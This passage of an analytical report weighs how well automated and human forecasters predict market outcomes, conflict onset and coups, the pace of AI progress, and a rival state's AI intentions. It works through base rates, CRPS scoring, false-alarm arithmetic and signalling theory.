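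General-purpose models have done badly at trading on their forecasts. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), six leading models each received $10,000 to trade for 57 days on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, and lost between 16% and 31%. But these losses are weak evidence about forecasting skill, because trading results also depend on how much a model bets and on which markets. *Prediction Arena* (2026), the original report of the experiment, found that over one month the same models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, another such exchange.

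A model adds more to an existing forecast if it has not seen that forecast first. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing the model the existing forecast roughly halved what it could add. Park, Tetlock and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, found something similar with two earlier models. Seeing the human crowd's median made the models' forecasts 17–28% more accurate, but averaging the human forecast with the model's original one worked better. An intelligence agency could apply this by recording the model's forecast and its analysts' forecasts separately, then combining them.

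### Secret programmes

A market price is informative when some traders know something relevant and expect to be paid for it. Neither condition is likely to hold for a rival's secret AI programme. People who know about the programme risk prison if they trade on what they know, and a market on whether it exists can't pay out while the answer stays secret. A platform could still list the question, but the price would mostly reflect public reporting that a machine forecaster can also read.

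*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found a small-scale version of this problem in online markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. The crowd was too optimistic, and the error persisted partly because the information that would have corrected it was held by the person with the goal. On the first day, other people's trades moved prices only about half as far towards the outcome as in markets on outside events. Personal goals differ greatly from state programmes, but an outsider judging whether a rival will meet its announced AI targets is in a similar position, because the rival's officials know whether the work is on schedule and the outsider sees mainly the announcement.

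Asking several models is a poor substitute for a market. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models removes only about 15% of the variance in their errors, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Three systems that agree about a secret programme may all be repeating the same mistaken news report.

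Models added most in thin markets, where the existing forecast had few people behind it. But a high weight for the model means only that it helps relative to a weak alternative, and both may be far from the truth. Tiwari and colleagues could estimate the right weights because they had thousands of questions with known answers. No agency has a comparable record for secret AI programmes, so an agency would have to guess how much weight to give the model.

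## Can they warn of wars, coups and other sudden breaks?

Automated systems can forecast fairly well how a war already under way will continue, but they are unreliable at warning of a new one. This is partly because new wars and coups are rare, and even a very good detector of rare events raises mostly false alarms. Language models often reason sensibly about a crisis once it is in the news, but nobody yet knows how often they would also predict wars that never happen.

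### How conflict models work

VIEWS, a model run by PRIO and Uppsala University, forecasts how many people will die each month in armed conflicts involving a government. It covers every country, as well as squares of land about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. ACLED, whose database of political violence supplies some of ForecastBench's questions, has a model called the Conflict Alert System (CAST). According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, it forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, rather than deaths, in each province over the next six four-week periods, with new forecasts every week.

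CAST builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. A tree might first split provinces by whether they had battles last month, then by whether armed groups there recently signed a ceasefire. Other inputs include violence in neighbouring provinces, population, infant mortality and political institutions. Because the province forecasts may not add up to the country forecast, the software adjusts both until they do. It then uses the size of past errors to calculate a range around each forecast.

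For July 2023, CAST forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting. The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) reports that all three numbers were right and that UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a funder, lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users of VIEWS. But these users rarely tell PRIO what they do with the forecasts, so there is little evidence on whether the warnings have changed decisions.

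A forecast of deaths needs a different score from a yes-or-no forecast. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, describe a contest in which each model had to give probabilities for the whole range of possible death tolls. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *I*(*x*))² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that *x* or fewer people die, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if *x* or fewer people did die and 0 if more did. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. A lower score is better. If a model forecasts a single number, its score is the size of its error.

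CRPS has the same weakness as the Brier score. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a massacre that kills 120 people next month and will otherwise have no deaths. A model that reports those odds has an expected score of 120 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.188. A model that rules out deaths has an expected score of 1.2. The correct warning improves the score by only 1%, so a ranking by CRPS is weak evidence of which model would warn of a massacre.

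### Continuation and onset

The continuation of an existing conflict is much easier to forecast than the onset of a new one, because last month's fighting is a good guide to next month's. ACLED's chief data scientist told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict.

The VIEWS challenge shows how useful that one fact is for forecasting. In June 2024, thirteen teams submitted 24 models to forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, along with forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023 that used only data from before that year. Hegre and colleagues compared the models with baselines simple enough to work out on a spreadsheet. The table gives the baselines' scores for whole countries.

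| Baseline | What it forecasts | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Past year | The range of monthly deaths in that country over the last 12 months | 49.36 |
| World history | A random draw from all countries' monthly deaths over 20 years | 56.17 |
| Always peace | No deaths anywhere | 56.84 |
| Latest month | The latest known month's deaths, repeated all year | 158.16 |

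"Always peace" scores almost as well as "world history" because 87% of country-months have no conflict deaths. The latest-month baseline did so badly mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679. It repeated the October 2022 death toll for every month of 2023. Deaths that year averaged about 54 per country-month, so an error that large must have come from predicting far too many. Assuming that a war will continue can therefore produce large errors when the war dies down.

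In February 2025, while the contest was still running, PRIO reported that the past-year baseline led the rankings for both countries and smaller areas. This baseline assigns a zero chance of any deaths to a country that had none in the previous 12 months, so the top-ranked country forecast could not warn of a new war in such a country.

More complex models do improve forecasts somewhat. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came first in the contest for small areas, which estimates whether anyone will die in each square of land and then how many. On the earlier test years, its CRPS was 10–12% better than "always peace" from 2018 to 2020, but only 1–2% better in 2021 and 2022, by far the deadliest years. Mittermaier and colleagues argue from a simulation that small differences in score can reflect large differences in quality, because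 nearly all the squares are peaceful and any model gets those right. This defence is reasonable, but they trace the improvement to regions already affected by conflict.

The errors in their forecasts follow the same pattern. In one square of Cameroon near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of any deaths below 1%, but many people died. Most of its false alarms were for squares close to active fighting. Like other systems, it was better at predicting where people would die than when.

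In an earlier VIEWS contest, teams forecast how much monthly deaths would rise or fall in African countries between October 2020 and March 2021, a period that included the outbreak of war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) found in *United they stand* that, on a measure that rewards getting the direction right, every country-level entry did worse than a forecast of no change.

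Adding political and economic data may not improve conflict forecasts much. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a model whose only input is the pattern of past violence in space and time. It outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used geography and records of protest, on all three kinds of violence tested. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that such data adds little because poverty and weak institutions raise the risk of war but barely change from month to month, so they help a model identify dangerous places but not predict when fighting will start.

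Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that the team there finds only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only once strife has begun. Scognamillo considers all available models unreliable at predicting the onset of a new conflict. This is one user's judgement, but the agency has adopted VIEWS and has no obvious reason to understate its value. The contest results also support Scognamillo's view.

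The Conflict Forecast project estimates that about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one ending (The National, 2023). A model that focuses on countries just out of a war can therefore predict many outbreaks. The remaining 10%, which researchers call the "hard problem", are the ones most like a sudden break by a stable great power.

### Why the break itself is hard to see

Sometimes the event that triggers a conflict is too small to appear in any dataset. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) gives the example of teenagers in the Syrian city of Dara'a who painted graffiti on school walls in 2011. The authorities tortured them, and the protests that followed grew into a civil war. Even perfect data on Syria's economy and institutions would not have included the graffiti. Scognamillo makes the related point that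 inequality may be less likely to set off conflict than a change in how people perceive it.

People miss these breaks too. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2019 and sent troops into Tigray in November 2020, which surprised most foreign governments. Even investors, who lose money when they are wrong, widely underestimate the risk of war and are surprised when one starts, according to research on government bonds cited by Murphy and colleagues.

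Software that reads the news can also raise false alarms. In June 2019, an automated event database called ICEWS classified 25 events between the United States and Iran, most of them hostile statements, as comparable in severity to nuclear war. Another database, Phoenix, recorded a hippopotamus attack at Victoria Falls as a conflict between the United States and Zimbabwe. Current language models would probably not make the second mistake, but telling an empty threat from a real one is still hard for both people and software.

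### How often a warning is right

Accounts of successful warnings usually leave out false alarms. In April 2023, Conflict Forecast recorded a surge in talk of military activity in Russian media. The Wagner paramilitary group mutinied two months later, and one of the project's researchers said the surge might have been a signal. That is possible, but judging the surge's value as a warning would require knowing how many similar surges led to nothing.

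The arithmetic is unforgiving when the event is rare. Suppose a coup has a 1% chance of happening in any given country in any given year. A detector catches 90% of coups and raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one, which would be excellent performance. Over 10,000 country-years:

- There are 100 coups, and the detector warns of 90 of them.
- There are 9,900 years without a coup, and the detector raises a false alarm in 495 of them.
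- Of the 585 warnings, 90 are right, or about 15%.

The detector gives the correct answer in 95% of country-years, which is less often than a program that never warned of anything, since that program would be correct in 99%.

In general, the share of warnings that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of real events that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of uneventful years in which it raises a false alarm. The table applies the same detector to events of different rarity.

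| Yearly probability of the event | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

This is another reason conflict models are more useful in violent places. Further fighting is likely there, so most warnings would be right even if the detector were no better than elsewhere. To make half of its warnings right for an event that happens in 1% of years, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of uneventful years to about 0.9%, without missing more real events.

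A coup warning that is right 15% of the time can still be useful. It means a coup is 15 times more likely than the usual 1%, which is enough to justify assigning more analysts or taking more satellite pictures. It is a poor reason to take any step that would be damaging or hard to reverse if the warning turned out to be false. The absence of a warning is also useful, since it lowers the chance of a coup from 1% to about 0.1%.

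### RAND's forecast for Iran

The think-tank RAND finished a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting in February 2026. For its May article, The Economist asked RAND for the system's forecast on a popular uprising in Iran, which had recently been at war with the United States and Israel. The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced before 2027, which was higher than many experts would have said. It had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs and outputs, although RAND's staff normally do so for government clients.

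No single outcome can show whether 20% was a good forecast. Suppose a sceptic had said 5%. If the regime survives, the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1, because the sceptic gave survival a 95% chance and RAND's system gave it 80%. If the regime falls, the evidence favours RAND's system by 4 to 1, but the sceptic could still fairly reply that 5% events do happen. People could also disagree about whether a forced change of leadership within the same system counts as "replacement".

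Only a long series of forecasts could show whether a system's probabilities are accurate. For example, it would take roughly 100 independent forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence whether events that a system puts at 20% happen 20% of the time or only 10%. RAND could collect that many on strikes, votes and border clashes, but not on the collapse of governments like Iran's, and good results on common events might not carry over to rare ones.

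Agreement with other forecasters is also weak support. On 4 May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the Iranian regime would fall before 2027 at 19%, according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* (2026). RAND's system gave almost the same number, but it and the traders may have relied on the same news reports, or the system's inputs may have included the market's odds.

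### Language models during the Iran war

Language models might be better than statistical models at predicting the onset of conflict, because they can interpret evidence that datasets have no variable for, such as a speech or a troop movement. The Iran war allowed a cleaner test than most because it began after the models' training data ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested leading models at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026. At each moment, it gave them only the news available by then and asked three to five questions about what would happen next, 42 in all.

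The models often gave more weight to incentives, military costs and physical limits than to political rhetoric, and some predicted escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions, such as those that followed attacks on oil facilities, than on political signals among several governments. At first they predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, but as the news got worse they moved towards predicting a long regional war of attrition.

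This is encouraging evidence about how the models reason in a crisis, but much weaker evidence about whether they can give early warning. Ten of the 11 moments fall on or after 28 February, the day of the first American and Israeli strikes, so most of the questions concern a war already under way. The war had also started by the time Li and colleagues chose the moments, partly from interviews with five people in the region. A model that predicted war in every crisis would have seemed accurate on the opening questions. To test whether these models can distinguish real danger from bluster, researchers would need to ask them the same questions during crises that ended without war.

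The models' early optimism fits a wider finding that language models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when given new evidence. That finding comes from EvolveCast, a 2025 test that Li and colleagues cite. However, the agent in the WorldAtlas example changed its forecast greatly after two pieces of news. For rare events, slow revision can be a serious fault, because the forecast probability starts very low and has to rise a long way.

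Suppose the 1% event above has two independent warning signs, each as good as the detector. Each sign appears 90% of the time when the event is coming and 5% of the time when it is not, so it is 18 times as likely when the event is coming. A forecaster who revises correctly multiplies the odds by 18 for each sign that appears, while one who revises by half as much on the log-odds scale multiplies them by about 4.2.

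| | Correct revision | Half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sign | 1% | 1% |
| After one sign | 15% | 4% |
| After two signs | 77% | 15% |

An official who read the slow forecaster's 15% might order a review when the evidence already justified preparing for the event. A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by counting the same evidence twice. If both signs come from a single leaked document, the correct figure is still 15%, and the forecaster who jumped to 77% has raised a false alarm.

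Statistical models have their own delay because their input data arrive late. The VIEWS challenge forecasts for July 2024 used conflict records that ended in April. A government that relied on them would have needed other sources for events in May and June.

### A secret AI crash programme

A rival's decision to start a secret AI crash programme is an onset, and among the hardest to predict. There has been no earlier AI race, so nobody can count past cases to find a base rate, and the chance that a warning is right depends heavily on that rate. Reasonable people could put the yearly chance of a real rival starting such a programme at 1% or at 10%. With the excellent detector described above, a warning would be right 15% of the time at the lower rate and 67% of the time at the higher one.

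The detector's own error rates would be guesses too. To measure them, an agency would need many past years for which it now knows whether a rival had started a secret programme. Collecting enough new cases would take too long. A government watching two rivals, each with a 1% yearly chance of starting a programme, would get a false alarm about once a decade and a correct warning about once in 55 years. The detector would also probably miss more than one programme in ten, because the rival would be hiding the evidence. If it caught only half, a warning about a 1% event would be right just 9% of the time.

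Checking more often could produce more false alarms. A machine forecaster is cheap enough to run every month, but a 5% chance of a false alarm each month adds up to about a 46% chance of at least one in a year, if the errors are independent. An agency that kept rewording its question until a forecast looked alarming would raise that chance further.

Automated forecasts are likely to be more useful for a programme that is already known. Forecasting whether a rival will finish an announced data centre on time, or keep raising a published research budget, is closer to extending a trend than to predicting a sudden break, so last year's figures are a reasonable starting point. The Iran study also suggests that language models handle physical and economic limits better than political signals. An analyst could therefore ask a model how much electricity or how many chips a suspected programme would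 need, and then look for them. That would narrow down where a secret programme could be, though it would not show that one exists.

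## Can they forecast how fast AI will advance?

Forecasters have predicted the speed of AI progress poorly, usually underestimating it. Most of the evidence is about human forecasters, because hardly anyone has published a series of machine forecasts on the subject. But the best machine forecasters have only matched superforecasters, who predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts did.

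The pace of AI progress matters in a race because it determines how long a lead lasts. Suppose a state is 12 points ahead of a rival on some measure of capability and thinks the rival gains one point a month. The rival would then need a year to reach the leader's present level, which leaves room for six months of safety testing. If the rival really gains two points a month, it would need only six months, and the tests would use up the whole lead. A government can also overestimate the pace. If it expects a decisive system next year, it may skip its safety tests to beat a rival that is ten years from building one.

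### The Millennium Prize Problems

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One example is a forecast from summer 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. Alexander doesn't link to the forecast or say who made it, so its exact wording is unclear.

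AI solved two of the problems within months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had settled the question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and cost an estimated $10 million or more, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

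Other forecasters had also expected a long wait. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from only 17 people was December 2035. Manifold's play-money market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* did better, with a 27% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

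The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered that round in August and September 2025. Both groups gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2030. For 2040, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert median of 60%.

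The rules for resolving the questions make these numbers harder to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counted as solved only once the Clay institute said so. Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so Mayland gave just 2% for 2027. That forecast will almost certainly earn a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0004, because a proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028. An official who read the 2% as a judgement of what AI could do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

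*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Claude was asked to forecast the proof. Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05% and dismissed anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake was to overlook that someone who asks about a particular effort and window may have heard that the effort worked. This was a single answer from a chatbot, not the output of a full forecasting system, but an intelligence analyst's question may contain the same kind of clue if a secret report prompted it.

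Just before the announcement, the Metaculus crowd still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and in July it had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there rarely update, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Traders then became much more optimistic about P versus NP, another Millennium Problem. Within about a week, the market price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. A government that has just been surprised by a rival could overreact in the same way.

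### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. Most were fairly junior, and many worked in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
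| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths with known answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

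These forecasters were almost exactly right about progress on two benchmarks, but predicted too little on two others and too much on one. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, at least on test scores. These forecasters overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

They were worse at forecasting consequences. The revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure, but that explains only part of their error. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all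 three, including the weapons rating, which a rival's defence ministry would care about most.

### The expert panel

LEAP's members forecast slower progress than Epoch's respondents did. Todd, a panel member, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

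Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd chose which forecasts to score and has long argued that AI may advance quickly, so the selection could favour that view.

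An older tournament produced much the same ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers forecasts that 169 superforecasters and experts made in 2022. On four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The worst miss was a gold-medal performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, so the superforecasters were not simply bad forecasters. They were not sceptical of every new technology either, since both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

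Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who best forecast AI progress succeeded by taking trend lines seriously, but that their forecasts about politics and geopolitics have been worse. Judging an AI race requires skill at forecasting both AI progress and geopolitics.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

One explanation is that forecasters took their base rates from slower periods. Mayland noted that the Millennium Problems were about 100 years old on average and that people had solved one of the seven. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, or about a 0.9% chance each year that someone would solve one of the remaining six. Counting only from 2000, when Clay offered the prizes, gives one solution in 26 years, or about 4% a year. The 5% forecast of summer 2026 is close to the second figure. Both rates come from human mathematicians working without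 capable AI, so neither is much of a guide to what 10,000 agents could do.

Todd gives a similar account of the benchmark forecasts. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a related fault in two well-known long-range models. Both used the growth of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to predict when AI would reach human level, and both underestimated that growth.

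If this explanation is right, extending the recent trend should beat expert judgement, and in one case it did. The ForecastBench trend line missed the date of likely parity by only four months. Good Judgment reports that in LEAP's survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to take the lead in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Taking the lead is a slightly higher bar than parity. In the 2022 tournament, too, neither individual forecasters nor their combined median did better than simple trend extrapolation.

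But a trend in test scores does not show when a new ability will appear. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to rise but gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem by December 2027, partly because finding a new idea seemed much harder than solving a problem with a known answer. Specialists also underestimated AI's ability to do original mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a leading journal and has since conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

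The other explanation is bad luck. Alexander reports that some experts see no real problem with AI forecasts, and there are fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. If the errors on *n* questions have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the questions carry about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

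independent ones. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. One unexpected advance in training methods can make a forecaster wrong on all five.

The four AI questions from 2022 allow a rough check of whether superforecasters were just unlucky. They gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions were independent, these probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen. If one common cause decided all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. So bad luck is possible but not very likely, even on the assumption that favours it most.

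Forecasts of AI progress have not always been too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts in a 2016 survey, in which 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, "just right" overall. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, forecasters gave a 1% chance that this would happen before July 2025, and it did not. The evidence favours slow base rates over luck as the explanation for forecasts that were too slow, but it comes mostly from a single period of acceleration. Adding a fixed correction to every forecast would be risky, because it would fail as soon as progress slowed.

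### DeepSeek and the Chinese–American gap

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and coding tests. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry.

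American officials had wanted a much larger gap. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies, and limits on chip exports to China followed within weeks. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a government commission on AI and national security, put the American lead at two or three years. Neither man gave a probability that anyone could score, and there seems to be no scored forecast of the gap from before the release.

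OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months before R1 appeared, so the lag between those two models was far shorter than Schmidt's estimate. But by then OpenAI had announced results for a stronger model, o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and China was further behind that model. There was also public warning of R1, because DeepSeek had shown a preview in November 2024. An analyst would have struggled to ask the right question much earlier, since the public had not seen a model like o1 before September.

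By October 2026, one comparison put China and the United States almost level in AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave 55 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 each to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked higher than Kimi, so on that index China lagged by no more than the time since Opus 5.5's release.

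A lead on one index does not mean a lead in everything that matters to a government, however, and the firm could test only models that their makers had shown to outsiders. OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes depended on thousands of agents and millions of dollars of computing as well as a good model. Two states whose public models score the same could therefore differ greatly in what they can do with them. An estimate of the gap would need to include each side's computing power and unreleased models as well as its test scores.

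## Can they tell what a rival state intends to do with AI?

Automated forecasters can help predict a rival state's public acts, such as a new law or a larger budget, but they are a weak guide to the purpose behind those acts. Even an exact measure of the rival's AI capabilities would not show how it intends to use them. A state that builds a huge AI data centre may want to overtake its competitors, modernise its factories, or both. Its leaders know more about their intentions than any outsider, may gain by giving a false impression, and can change their minds after the forecast.

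### Why asking does not help

The standard account of this problem comes from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly for both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects $30 from a war, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it will win, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

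The two governments could clear up their disagreement by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has private information, such as military secrets or its real willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. A government may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so the other side doesn't prepare.

Fearon uses a model to show why a state learns nothing from a rival's announcement when bluffing carries no penalty. State B announces which interests it would fight for, and state A then decides how much to take. If A took less whenever B sounded determined, B would sound determined whether it was or not. A knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. Likewise, if a trade ministry asks a rival whether it would respond to chip restrictions with a crash AI programme, and a "yes" would stop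 the restrictions, the rival has reason to say yes even if it has no such plan.

A forecaster cannot correct for misleading government statements by discounting them all equally, because a government might overstate its AI progress to persuade a rival that chip restrictions have failed, or understate it to avoid new ones.

Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even costless statements can carry information. A threat over one issue may damage the whole relationship, which discourages states from making threats they don't mean. For example, the United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Beijing could lose that channel by making a threat over chips, the threat would be more credible than Fearon's basic model implies.

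Even leaders who are honest about their intentions may later change them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's ideas to AI far beyond human ability. It treats private information as one cause of war but puts more weight on commitment problems, which arise when a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain. A government might sincerely plan to share the benefits of such a system, then change its mind once it was strong enough to ignore everyone else. A correct forecast of its original intention would not have predicted that change.

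### Signals and indices

Some evidence is harder to fake than an announcement. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes the distinction between signals and indices that Jervis, a political scientist, drew in a 1970 book. A signal is something a state can easily say or do whatever its real plans. An index is evidence the state can't fake, either because faking it would demand too much or because the evidence is too much a part of what the state is.

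The difference affects how much a forecast should change. As with the warning signs of a coup, an analyst multiplies the odds that the rival is racing by how many times more likely the evidence is if it is racing than if it is not.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has started a crash AI programme. The rival's leader then gives a speech calling AI decisive for the nation. If leaders with a crash programme would give that speech 90% of the time and leaders without one 80% of the time, the estimate rises to only 33%. If satellite pictures instead show a new data centre that a state with a crash programme would build 60% of the time and a state without one 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 72%.

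But evidence that is impossible to fake can still be a poor guide to intentions. If a state interested only in industry would build the same data centre 40% of the time, the estimate rises from 30% to only 39%. This problem is common with AI, because the chips that train a more powerful model can also run existing models for factories and hospitals.

The table sorts the main kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake. This order is a judgement and could differ in particular cases.

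| Evidence | How hard it is to fake | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | Very easy | Whether the leader means it, and which audience it is for |
| National plans | Easy to write, but misleading ones also misdirect the state's own officials | Which of many listed goals come first |
| Announced budgets | Fairly easy, since a government can relabel old spending or never pay out | What the money buys |
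| Export rules | Harder, because they can cost the state's own companies business | Whether the aim is to keep a lead, prevent misuse or gain a bargaining chip |
| Chip purchases | Hard, because chips are expensive, though a buyer can hide purchases behind intermediaries | Whether the chips train new models or run existing ones |
| Working data centres | Hardest, because they need land, buildings and a great deal of power | Who uses them, and for what |

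An announced data centre is the same kind of evidence as a budget. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, notes that American companies have announced many more data centres than they are on track to finish, and recommends watching how many are completed. The same advice applies to a rival's projects.

Language-model forecasters read mostly text, so the evidence they can most easily collect is near the top of the table. This is a weakness even if the rival never plants false material. An agency can reduce it by giving the system satellite findings, customs records and electricity data as well as news.

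### Two readings of China's aims

In March 2026 China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. The plan "sets out the strategic intentions of the state", according to EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. But it doesn't make clear whether Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do basically any mental task a person can. It has only part of a sentence on the subject, a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

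Readers took very different things from those words:

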